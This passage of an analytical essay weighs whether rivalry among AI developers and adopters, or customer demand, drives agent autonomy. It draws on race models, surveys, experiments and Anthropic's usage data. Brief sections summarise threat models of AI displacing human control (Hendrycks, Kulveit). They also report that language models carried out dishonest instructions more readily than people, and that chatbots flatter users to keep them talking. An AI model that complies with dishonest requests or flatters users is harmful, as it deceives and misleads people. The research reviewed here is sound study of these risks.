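| The companies race | 50% | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule for all, chosen for their joint benefit | 0.06% | 6% |

Racing companies get through the takeoff period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under the common rule. Removing the contest for the prize closes about 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule, but only about 39% if each company already counts all the danger it creates. The contest and the companies' failure to count all that danger multiply each other's effects, so the share of the gap Gan attributes to the contest depends on which cause he removes first. He reports an average of 65%.

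Even that figure depends heavily on Gan's starting assumptions. With a full-speed risk of 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of the contest so that three companies would race at exactly the speed he had assumed. Still, the exercise shows that impatience and shared danger alone couldn't produce such a fast race in this model.

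More companies make the race worse in the main version of Gan's model. Two companies devote 11% of their computing to research, three devote 50%, and four devote 95%, the most the model allows. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects a loss from reaching AGI. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another firm, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

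*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) compares rivals with a monopolist. Two firms keep advancing a technology until they decide to stop for good, and each advance raises profits but also the risk of a disaster that ruins both. An advance is worth making if the percentage increase in profits is greater than the risk of disaster. Suppose the next advance carries a 4% risk. It would raise a lone firm's profits by only 3%, so that firm stops. A firm with an equally advanced rival would gain 5%, because it would also win business from that rival, so the rivals may continue.

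Competing firms always advance the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but not necessarily further. If a rival's progress cuts a firm's profits by the same percentage however advanced the firm is, an advance that would raise its profits by 3% without the rival also raises them by 3% with the rival. The rivals then stop exactly where a monopolist would, so a developer can lose a lot of money to a competitor without having any more reason to advance the technology.

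Fudenberg and Koh also find that information can make a race safer, the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found. In the earlier model, teams learn about each other's skill and choose their precautions only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm sees whether the other has stopped and can respond, so stopping can persuade a rival to stop too. If firms learn this too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. In a related model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a company sees the capabilities its rival has developed internally only after a delay. For example, a rival would have trouble seeing agents that only a developer's own staff use.

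Rivalry can also slow developers down. In the model by Choi and colleagues, two firms decide whether to release a technology now or test it privately first. Releasing early wins customers, which can cause a race to the bottom. But if the two technologies are likely to share flaws and private testing isn't very informative, each firm may prefer to let the other release first and learn from its accidents. Private testing may be similarly uninformative for agents that run for days in unfamiliar settings.

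### Whether competition speeds innovation

Economists disagreed about how rivalry affects innovation long before anyone applied the question to AI. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a competitive industry does, because the invention would replace profits the monopolist already has. Economists now call this the replacement effect.

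Suppose a monopolist earns 10 from supervised assistants and would earn 12 from autonomous agents that replaced them, a gain of only 2. A newcomer that could take the whole market with the same agents would gain 12. If the agents cost 5 to develop, only the newcomer has a reason to develop them.

This holds only if the monopolist's position is safe. If it expected the newcomer to succeed and leave it with only 3, launching the agents first would be worth 9, so it would pay the 5. The effect is also weaker if agents bring in new customers instead of replacing assistants that customers already pay for.

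In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, tracing an inverted U. They compared British firms' patents between 1973 and 1994 with the profit margins in their industries, using low margins as a sign of strong competition.

They explain the curve by distinguishing firms that are level with each other from firms that have fallen behind. Level firms innovate to escape competition, and the tougher the competition, the more they gain by getting ahead. Firms that have fallen behind can only hope to catch up, and tougher competition makes catching up less profitable. When competition is weak, most industries consist of level firms, so more competition increases innovation. When competition is already strong, more industries have a leader and a follower, and further competition reduces innovation.

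It isn't clear where AI developers are on this curve. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. It describes the market as highly oligopolistic, though leading firms still face strong pressure. If the leaders are nearly level, more competition should make them innovate faster, while some smaller developers may stop trying to catch up.

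In the model by Aghion and colleagues, a developer with a secure lead eases off, as the rivalry explanation predicts. But they assume that a leader can never get more than one step ahead, because followers can copy its previous technology. Another advance would therefore gain the leader nothing. A real leader might keep going because its customers would pay for the next version. The curve also covers innovation of every kind, and AI developers could escape competition by making their systems cheaper or more accurate without making them more autonomous.

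Michael Spence examined how a monopolist chooses product quality in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975). He showed that the monopolist considers how much quality is worth to the customers who are close to leaving, since they limit the price it can charge. Other customers may value quality much more or much less.

Suppose half of a monopolist's customers would pay 8 more for autonomy, and the other half, who are close to leaving, would pay only 1 more. To keep everyone while charging a single price, the monopolist can raise that price by only 1, so it won't offer autonomy that costs 3 per customer in accidents. The average customer, however, values autonomy at 4.5. Now suppose the customers close to leaving would pay 8 more, and the others, who value autonomy at 1, would stay even if the price rose by 8. The monopolist would then offer autonomy that costs 6 per customer, which is more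 than the average customer's value of 4.5.

A monopolist could therefore offer AI with more or less autonomy than its customers want on average. If it offered less, a rival entering the market might bring autonomy closer to what customers wanted, and the increase would look like the result of a race. The problem is smaller when each customer can choose how much to supervise the AI, as Claude Code's users can, or when the developer can charge separately for autonomy.

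### When caution pays

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains when competition need not reduce safety. Customers can choose safer products, courts can make companies pay for the harm they cause, and regulators can keep unsafe products off the market. If these pressures are strong enough, companies don't gain a competitive advantage by cutting corners on safety.

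Customer pressure works only if customers care about the harm and can tell which product is safer, which is less likely when the harm is rare or falls on someone else. Liability works less well when nobody can trace the harm to its cause, or when the damage is more than the company could pay. Regulators may know much less about a new technology than the companies they oversee. Where all three pressures are weak, a company can get ahead by spending less on safety, and its competitors then do the same. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) summarises the argument that the companies all end up spending less on safety than they would prefer, while their relative positions stay much the same. In the invented game, these companies are the developers that drop supervision and earn 8.

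In the game, liability and regulation raise *c*. Customers can also make *s* negative. If enough of them distrust unsupervised agents, a developer that offers only those agents will lose customers to one that keeps people in charge, so competition for customers will favour supervision. With *d* still at 2 but *s* at −3, neither developer would offer autonomy even if accidents cost nothing.

Choi and colleagues calculate how much liability a monopolist should face. A developer compares its profit with the harm it has to pay for, while the comparison for society also includes customers' gains and the harm the developer doesn't pay for. The two comparisons agree when the ratio of unpaid to paid harm equals the ratio of customers' gains to profit. If customers gain 3 for every 1 of profit, a monopolist that pays for a quarter of the harm will release its product at the right time. If it had to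 pay for all the harm, it would wait too long. With two developers, the right level of liability isn't enough, because each can still gain by releasing before the other.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says firms tend to underinvest in safety in highly competitive markets with high fixed costs, low marginal costs and strong network effects, and that the market for general-purpose AI has these features. But the research behind this comes from economic theory and other industries, and the report says direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are lacking.

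### Competition among the customers

AI companies' customers also have competitors. Suppose two accounting firms each earn 10. An unsupervised agent would save either firm 2 in staff time but cost it 4 in mistakes. It would also make the firm faster, winning it 3 of the other firm's business unless that firm had an agent too. These numbers are the same as in the developers' dilemma.

A firm with no competitors would refuse the agent even if it were free. If two firms compete, each will pay up to 1 for it. A single AI developer can therefore sell the agent to both at just under 1, leaving each with a little over 7 instead of the 10 it would have had if the agent had never existed. The developer sees two willing customers, so adopter rivalry becomes part of *d*. This demand would disappear if the accounting firms stopped competing, so demand for autonomy is partly a product of competition,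 though the firms' own clients may be happy to get their accounts sooner.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, explains this kind of pressure in evolutionary terms. Natural selection requires only that things vary, that their traits persist, and that those traits affect how widely they spread. AI systems differ from each other, developers base new ones on old ones, and companies and armies keep the ones that help them compete. Like Gwern, Hendrycks expects organisations that hand more decisions to AI to outcompete cautious ones. AI systems with little supervision would then spread even if most people would have preferred something else.

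Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions such as economies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Competition gives each firm a reason to hand some control to AI, and as institutions need people less, they have less reason to look after them. This could happen through many small, sensible decisions, without any AI system seizing power.

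A formal model by Ely and Szentes, described in *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), comes close to this worry. In the model, machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some copy themselves unusually fast, and buyers can't reliably distinguish them from the rest. The fast copiers take over until the economy produces only machines and human consumption falls to zero. This result requires both machines that can reproduce and buyers who can't identify the fast copiers, and today's coding agents hardly meet the first condition.

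Competition among firms that adopt AI can encourage caution. In Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), one AI provider supplies several competing firms, which pay for the accidents the AI causes, such as bad legal advice from a travel agency's chatbot. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can win business from the others, so each firm generally spends more on safety than the firms would choose if they acted together. The provider may still spend too little, because it can't collect the full value of a safer model in fees. Intense competition can also leave the firms with too little profit to pay for safety.

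Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that firms bear the costs of accidents. Hendrycks and Kulveit worry more about harms that no firm pays for. Whether rivalry between adopters encourages or discourages supervision probably depends on who pays for mistakes, and how soon. If a firm's unsupervised agent loses a client's money in its first week, competitors may wait before reducing supervision of their own agents.

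There is little evidence about how much adopting AI lets firms take business from each other. The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) reports that adopting non-generative AI isn't associated with significant increases in firms' market power. That could mean the advantage is small, or that competitors adopt at about the same time and cancel it out, as the accounting firms do.

### Competition and the design of agents

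Hadfield and Koh treat the effect of competition on the design of agents as largely an open question. They point out that an agent's value can depend on which agents other buyers have, since one that negotiates well against current agents may do badly against later ones. Each buyer might also want an agent with tougher goals than its opponent's, which could leave both sides worse off if they fail to reach a deal. The most autonomous agent won't necessarily win such a contest, and some buyers may prefer an agent that can say it needs a person's permission, because this makes it harder to pressure.

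*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) comes closest to testing which designs succeed. In its simulated job market, AI agents bid for work, train to improve their skills and build reputations. Agents instructed to assess their own skills, think about their rivals and plan ahead won one and a half times the market share of agents with standard instructions. This gives buyers in a competitive market a reason to want agents that plan. But no human approved any agent's steps, so the simulation can't show whether a supervised planner would have lost to an unsupervised one.

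### What the models need from the real world

If *d* is 2 and *c* is 4, the two developers in the invented game offer autonomy when *s* is 3 but not when it is 1. Models can show why the value of *s* matters, but not which value is closer to the truth for actual developers. Two companies selling unsupervised agents look the same whether accidents cost them 1, in which case each would have sold the agents without competition, or 4, in which case only competition made them do it.

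Sales alone also do not measure *d*, because they include customers who switched from a rival and customers who bought only because their own competitors had. Measuring *d* would require knowing what customers would pay for autonomy if no other developer offered it. The best evidence for *s* would be the number of customers who leave a developer because its assistant still asks for permission.

Even the sign of *c* is uncertain. If Anthropic's automated check catches dangerous commands better than people do in ordinary use, as it did in the company's tests, then replacing the prompts with it reduces accidents and *c* is negative. A developer with no rivals would then make the change even if customers didn't care either way. For an agent that runs a company's finances without any checks, *c* could be very large.

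The hardest term to measure may be *r*, because agents that developers use only for their own research generate no sales, and a company worried about its rivals has good reason to hide from them how much the agents help.

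## Surveys and experiments on how much autonomy people want

Economists' models can't measure how much customers value autonomy, the *d* of the invented game. Researchers can ask people, but the answers depend on whom they ask. A worker who uses an AI system, the employer who pays for it and a job applicant it assesses may all want different things. People also give up nothing by answering a survey. Experiments can require them to give up money or time for what they say they want, though usually in simpler situations than a real job.

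### What workers would hand over

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks. The tasks came from a US Department of Labor database, and all could be done on a computer and were done at least once a month. Workers first described their jobs in a short recorded interview. For each task they had done themselves, they rated how much they enjoyed it and how worried they would be about losing their job if an AI could do it. They then rated how much they would want an AI to do the task for them if it could do it completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

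The average answer was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks. Strong preferences were rare, with 7% of tasks averaging 4 or more and 6% averaging 2 or less. Tax preparers strongly wanted to hand over appointment scheduling (5.00), while ticket agents wanted to keep tracing lost baggage themselves (1.50). These extreme averages probably reflect only a few people's answers, since the survey collected at most about eight ratings per task on average. Workers in arts, design and media rated only 17.1% of their tasks above 3. One art director wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but asked for "No content creation."

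When workers rated a task 3 or higher, they chose reasons for the rating. The most common reason, at 69%, was that automation would free their time for higher-value work. Just under half said the task was repetitive, and as many said automation would improve the quality of their work. Workers tended to want less automation of tasks they enjoyed or thought their job depended on, but both relationships were weak.

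Differences between tasks accounted for only about 5% of the variation in workers' ratings, and the rest came from differences between workers and from chance. For almost any task, a developer could therefore find some users who are eager for the product and some who would hate it. This suggests that an adjustable level of autonomy may suit users better than any single default.

Shao and colleagues also created a five-level Human Agency Scale, which describes how much a person takes part in a task:

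- H1: the AI handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the AI needs minimal human input to do its best work.
- H3: the AI and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the AI needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the AI can't function without continuous human involvement.

H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations (45.2%). Editors were the only group that mostly chose H5. Shao and colleagues treat these choices as the levels workers desire, but the question was how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". Someone who expects an AI to make mistakes could answer H3 or H4 while wanting an AI that didn't make them.

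The interviews partly support this reading. Asked how they imagined using AI, 28% of workers expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45% didn't trust AI to be accurate or reliable, and 23% feared for their jobs. If unreliability is the main objection, workers may accept more autonomy as AI improves, though the art director's objection would remain even if the AI were flawless.

The researchers also had 52 AI experts judge how much human involvement the tasks required with the technology of the time. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and a lower level for about a quarter. The experts already thought AI could do most of a computer programmer's tasks alone. All these answers date from early 2025, and agents have become much more capable since.

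### Whether startups ignore what workers want

Shao and colleagues used a language model to match 1,723 AI companies backed by Y Combinator, an American startup investor, with the tasks their products were for. They divided the tasks into four zones according to how much workers wanted automation and how capable experts thought AI was. In their best-known finding, 41.0% of the company-task pairs fell in the two zones where workers had little desire for automation, which the paper calls a critical mismatch.

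This sounds like evidence against customer pull. If developers were responding to demand, they should avoid products that people don't want. But an appendix gives the share of all tasks in each zone:

| Zone | Workers' desire | AI capability | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Light | High | High | 43.1% |
| R&D Opportunity | High | Low | 12.7% |
| Red Light | Low | High | 31.6% |
| Low Priority | Low | Low | 12.6% |

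The two low-desire zones contain 44.2% of the tasks, so companies choosing tasks at random would have picked from these zones about 44% of the time, slightly more often than the real companies did. The number of companies per task also didn't differ significantly between zones. Startups seem to have paid little attention to workers' wishes, but they didn't favour unwanted tasks.

The matching method weakens even this conclusion. The language model linked a company to a task if the people who did that task were among the product's intended users, whether or not the product took the task over. Graphic designers gave low ratings to automating layouts and sketches, so a company selling them better drawing software would count toward the 41.0%, even if the designers loved it and kept doing all the designing themselves.

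The survey is also a poor measure of customer demand because it asked workers, who use most of these products, and not their employers, who usually pay for them. Accountants and auditors gave an average of only 1.75 to having AI prepare and examine financial records, but the owner of an accounting firm might pay for that to save on wages. A startup selling to the owner would be responding to its customer, even if the accountants disliked the result. To show that supply doesn't follow demand, one would need evidence that employers don't want these products either.

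Workers' wishes probably matter more where workers buy their own tools, as freelancers do, or can quietly stop using what their employer provides. Their wishes could also affect the design of agents, since an employer may choose one that asks for approval if staff won't use anything else. The Y Combinator comparison can't show either effect because it doesn't record who bought the products or how much supervision they required.

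### What employers report

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June 2026. Nearly three quarters of respondents who used AI in their own jobs were executives or senior managers, so the results mostly reflect the buyer's view. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. For smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%.

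Large employers are expanding their use of agents even though only 37% of all respondents said that AI had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as the year before. Some may expect the profit to come later. Others may fear that competitors will adopt agents first, which would make rivalry among adopters part of the demand.

The two figures aren't comparable enough to tell. The 37% covers every kind of AI and organisations of every size, and the large organisations that are scaling agents could be the ones already earning something. Some benefits may also take years to appear in the accounts. Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA* describes a similar gap, found in a working paper that surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of firms used AI, but 89% saw no effect on labour productivity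 over the previous three years. Much of that period came before companies could buy capable agents.

About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. This suggests that buyers weigh AI's benefits against its cost, rather than adopting it at any price just to keep up.

McKinsey's figures don't show how much autonomy these agents had, because a company where employees approve every step counts the same as one where nobody reviews the agents' work.

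According to eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss*, a survey by the software companies Notion and Vercel and the investment firm Amplify Partners received 1,053 responses from people who build AI systems. Among teams using agents, 65% let them write data only with a person in the loop, and 25% gave them full autonomy. Human approval was the most common way of controlling agents, used by 73%. The respondents had more experience with agents than most buyers, and the sponsors sell products to people like them, so other companies may be more cautious.

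A team may keep a person in the loop because its agents still make mistakes, because a regulator or client insists on it, or because people like to be in charge. Better models would mainly weaken the first reason.

Employers who buy agents may also know little about the work of supervising them. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 47% of middle managers and individual contributors had experienced at least one strain from AI, such as mental fatigue, pressure to take on more work or too much AI output, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers. A worker who can't keep up with an agent's output might want it to have more autonomy, so that it asks for approval less often, or less autonomy, so that it produces less.

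### What the public says about AI acting alone

Many polls ask how people would feel if an AI made decisions about them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 34% would let AI assist with hiring but not make the final decision, and 26% would accept the same for parole. People were more open to AI assisting with some of these decisions than to AI making them alone.

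Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans whom they would rely on to read a medical scan if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a person. It found that 81% wanted both, 14% wanted only a human and 3% wanted only the AI. The 14% were accepting a less accurate reading, but those who chose both were not necessarily doing so, since they may have thought that a person would catch some of the AI's errors.

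In another 2026 survey, by Johns Hopkins University, more than 73% of 2,122 American adults wanted a legal right to deal with a person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices. According to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026), this was true even of the people with the most positive views of AI.

Opinion is similar when the buyer is a government. In Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and Democrats and Republicans agreed at equal rates. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that the sample was 1,976 adults. The pollsters questioned them during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, when the subject was in the news.

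In each of these examples, someone other than the respondent chooses the AI. A hospital buys the scanner software and an employer buys the hiring software. Patients can sometimes go to another hospital, but prisoners can't choose their parole board. The polls are therefore better evidence of what voters might support than of how much autonomy AI developers can sell.

The consulting firm EY reports in *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) that in the previous six months, 16% of people worldwide had used an AI system that acted on their behalf without human intervention. Examples include the 11% who let AI manage their finances and carry out banking tasks, and the 9% who had ridden in a self-driving vehicle.

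Interest was highest for familiar, low-risk tasks. When EY asked about possible future uses, 36% said they would prefer an AI that automatically applied discounts at checkout to one that only assisted or made recommendations, and 34% said they would like an AI assistant to contact customer service and fix a problem without them. People seem quite willing to have an AI contact customer service for them, but seem to want a human to answer when they call themselves.

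Even so, only about a third of people wanted an AI to claim discounts without asking, although the task is low-risk. This is evidence that consumers aren't desperate for autonomy. They may benefit less from it than programmers do, because approving a discount takes much less time than approving a coding agent's commands, which can take hours.

### What experts say about competition

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous reasoning between rounds. The study ran between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. It covered 24 risks, and each expert rated the severity only of those they said they knew about. Sixty-eight experts rated "competitive dynamics".

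The study defines competitive dynamics as a race among AI developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Its average severity was 3.49 out of 5, tied for highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The estimate fell to about 7% if organisations and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, one of the largest falls among the 24 risks.

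"Catastrophic" covers more than a million deaths or financial losses of more than $100 billion. One participant pointed out that a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries would lose that much in a year of unemployment. The 16.6% figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance of mass death. The experts volunteered for a study of AI risk, so they may be more worried than others who know the field.

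Overreliance on AI ranked only 20th by severity. The study has no category for customers paying for too much autonomy, so this ranking doesn't show that experts consider competition among developers more dangerous than what customers want. The overreliance category includes emotional dependence on chatbots and misplaced trust in their answers, neither of which requires an agent. Overreliance also rose to eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most.

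The participants' comments show how hard it is to separate competition from demand. One expected market pressure to make companies release models they knew to be harmful, as carmakers and chemical companies have done with their products. Another blamed competition for chatbots that tell users whatever will keep them talking. That strategy works only if users like what they hear, so this is rivalry for customers. A third thought developers could ease the competitive pressure fairly easily, for example by policing one another through a jointly owned insurance company.

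Saeri and colleagues asked how bad the consequences of competition might be. A small cause can have terrible consequences, so their results can't show how much of the trend toward autonomy comes from competition.

### The price of keeping a decision

Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz tested whether people value making decisions for their own sake in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). Participants acting as principals could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or leave both choices to another participant, the agent. More effort made the project more likely to succeed but cost money. Each principal stated the lowest effort from the agent for which they would give up control. At that level of effort, keeping control and giving it up should have been equally attractive to the principal.

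The experimenters then turned each option into a lottery with the same chances and payments but no decision to make, and asked the principals what each lottery was worth. On average, the principals valued the one that matched delegation about 17% more. The two would have been worth the same to them if they had cared only about money, so they had been turning down better gambles to stay in charge.

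If the same premium applied to AI agents, someone who expected to make $100 by deciding personally would hand over the decision only if they expected the agent to make about $117. A tool AI that left the choice to its user would then have an advantage over an agent that cost the same and made the same mistakes. In the earlier invented example, supervision would be worth paying for even if it prevented no failures.

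It isn't clear that the premium applies to AI. The agents in the experiment were people with interests of their own, and principals may have disliked depending on them. The decisions also mattered, and the premium was larger when more money was at stake. Approving a program's commands dozens of times a day gives people little sense of being in charge. Claude Code's users accepted nearly every permission prompt but rejected many plans, so they may have valued making decisions but disliked being interrupted.

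A little control may also be enough to make people willing to use an algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey paid people to predict how well students had done on a standardised test. Participants could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which the researchers said was imperfect. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentile points. The higher uptake made theаdjusting group's predictions more accurate.

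A second experiment varied how much participants could adjust the model's predictions. Those who could change a prediction by only 2 points were about as willing to use the model as those who could change it by 10. They seemed to want some control over the result but not to care much about the amount.

This could make autonomy easier to sell. A developer might win over reluctant customers with a stop button or a few adjustable limits, while the agent still did almost everything alone. The customers might feel more in control than they were. But participants in these experiments were correcting numbers on a screen, and nothing happened while they decided. Someone whose agent is moving money may want more control than the ability to adjust a number by 2%.

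### Delegation as a way to avoid responsibility

People may also want to supervise AI less because they would rather not know exactly what it does for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues tested honesty by paying people more for reporting higher die rolls. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% of reports were honest.

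Other participants reported through a machine, and the experimenters varied how these participants instructed it. Some wrote explicit rules stating which number to report for each roll, and about three quarters of them were honest. Others only set a goal, by choosing a point between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, which let them cheat without spelling out a lie. No more than about 16% of this group chose full honesty.

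The researchers also found that language models were much more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Many people refused even when obeying would have earned them money. A customer who wants something improper done may therefore find an AI agent more convenient than a person.

Participants in the die-rolling task were not competing with anyone, so these results suggest a customer demand for autonomy that is unrelated to saving time. A sales manager might tell an agent to maximise sales and prefer not to read its messages to customers, because approving each one would make it harder to claim ignorance. Such a manager could want an unsupervised agent even if supervision took no time or money.

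Participants cheated more when they could give vague instructions, but the experimenters decided how each participant would instruct the machine, so the results don't show that people would pay extra for an agent that accepts vague instructions. Some participants may also have taken a setting labelled with profit at one end as a sign that cheating was acceptable.

### Programmers who won't work without AI

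METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, ran the experiment reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

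Customers can therefore want an AI product that doesn't save them any time. In the earlier game, *d* depends on what customers believe about autonomy, and these beliefs can be wrong for months. But the programmers may also have been getting something METR didn't measure, since work that takes 19% longer can still be attractive if it is less tiring.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and unexpectedly found that many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. According to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), some refused to join the trial, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI.

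This made the measurement unreliable. Programmers from the first trial appeared to finish tasks 18% faster with AI, and new participants 4% faster, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because participants were likely to hold back the tasks where AI helped most.

Programmers' refusals to submit some tasks to METR's trial may be more useful for estimating demand for AI than the task times are. METR paid $50 an hour, so a programmer who held back a two-hour task gave up $100 to avoid an even chance of having to do it without AI. Someone answering a poll gives up nothing. However, METR had paid $150 an hour in its first trial, and the lower rate probably explains some of the refusals.

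Both trials compared working with AI to working without it, and neither varied how often the AI had to ask for approval. They show how strongly some programmers want AI help, but not how much they want it to work unsupervised.

### Changing the amount of competition

Neither these experiments nor the race game by Fernández Domingos and Han varied the number of competitors, so they can't measure what rivalry adds.

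Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao did vary competition in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), though with an imaginary product instead of AI. Sellers could offer a cheap version that cost a bystander money, or a more expensive one that did not. Many Swiss participants bought and sold the harmless version, and buyers paid more for it. This remained broadly true when sellers faced more competition.

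This resembles the case in the invented game where *s* is negative and competition favours caution. But that caution depended on who the buyers were. The harmful version was much more common when the researchers ran the market in China, although outside the market, participants there cared about harm to others roughly as much as Swiss participants did. Buyers also showed less concern for the bystander than people making a similar choice outside a market.

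Buyers in that market also knew how much harm each version caused, which buyers of AI agents often won't.

A more direct experiment would pay people for work that an AI agent could do. Checking the agent's work would take time, and undetected mistakes would cost money. Some participants would earn money for their own results, and others for beating an opponent. If the second group checked less, the difference would measure the effect of rivalry between adopters. To measure the effect of rivalry between developers, some participants would have to design agents and sell them to the others, first as a monopolist and then against a competitor.

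## Usage and sales records

Usage records show what people do when their own work is at stake, though researchers can't vary the amount of competition in them, as they could in that experiment. AI companies log how often people approve an agent's actions, interrupt it or leave it alone. Buyers and public software projects also provide some evidence.

### Anthropic's study of real sessions

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. The API data covered thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but the researchers could see only individual actions, or tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude classified the interactions because privacy restrictions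 kept people from reading the conversations.

People gave Claude Code more autonomy as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

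Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to monitoring the work. That seems plausible, but the interruption figures are weak evidence of careful monitoring. Users who approve every action can stop a mistake by rejecting it, while users who have turned approvals off can stop it only by interrupting. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may attempt harder tasks.

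The median turn length stayed near 45 seconds, ranging from 40 to 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

On Anthropic's public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, probably in part because approving every step of a long task takes too much time. In manual checks, Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so Anthropic treats the shares for human involvement as upper bounds. But a customer's staff might review the finished work where Anthropic can't see it.

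### Why the longest turns got longer

The longest turns lengthened smoothly across Anthropic's model releases. Anthropic argues that their length would have jumped at each release if better models were the only cause. It suggests that experienced users were building trust and trying more ambitious tasks, and that the product itself was improving. Growing trust would be a change among customers, but the developer makes the product improvements, and rivalry could prompt those as easily as demand.

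The lack of jumps is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which would blur a sudden change, and users don't all switch to a new model on the day it appears. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) ran into the second problem in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, when they tried to measure how three new Claude models affected programmers' output at one company. They tested a date in August 2025 when no new model came out and found an effect just as large. The programmers had taken up each model over several months, so the researchers couldn't separate the effects of the releases from a general upward trend.

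Model launches seem to affect how many people use agents. According to Fast Company's *Inside OpenAI’s fast-growing Codex* (2026), Codex's weekly users tripled in the first two months of 2026, probably because of new models. The increase doesn't show whether each user gave Codex more autonomy.

Claude Code's settings may also explain the rise in automatic approval. At the time, the default was to ask before each action, so users who changed it could only move toward more autonomy. Some may have taken weeks to find a setting they would have chosen on the first day. New users used full automatic approval in a fifth of their sessions, before they could have built up much trust in Claude Code.

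The experienced users also weren't typical of those who started. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Casual users don't run that many sessions, and people who disliked working with an agent would have quit long before. The remaining users may have been keen on autonomy from the start.

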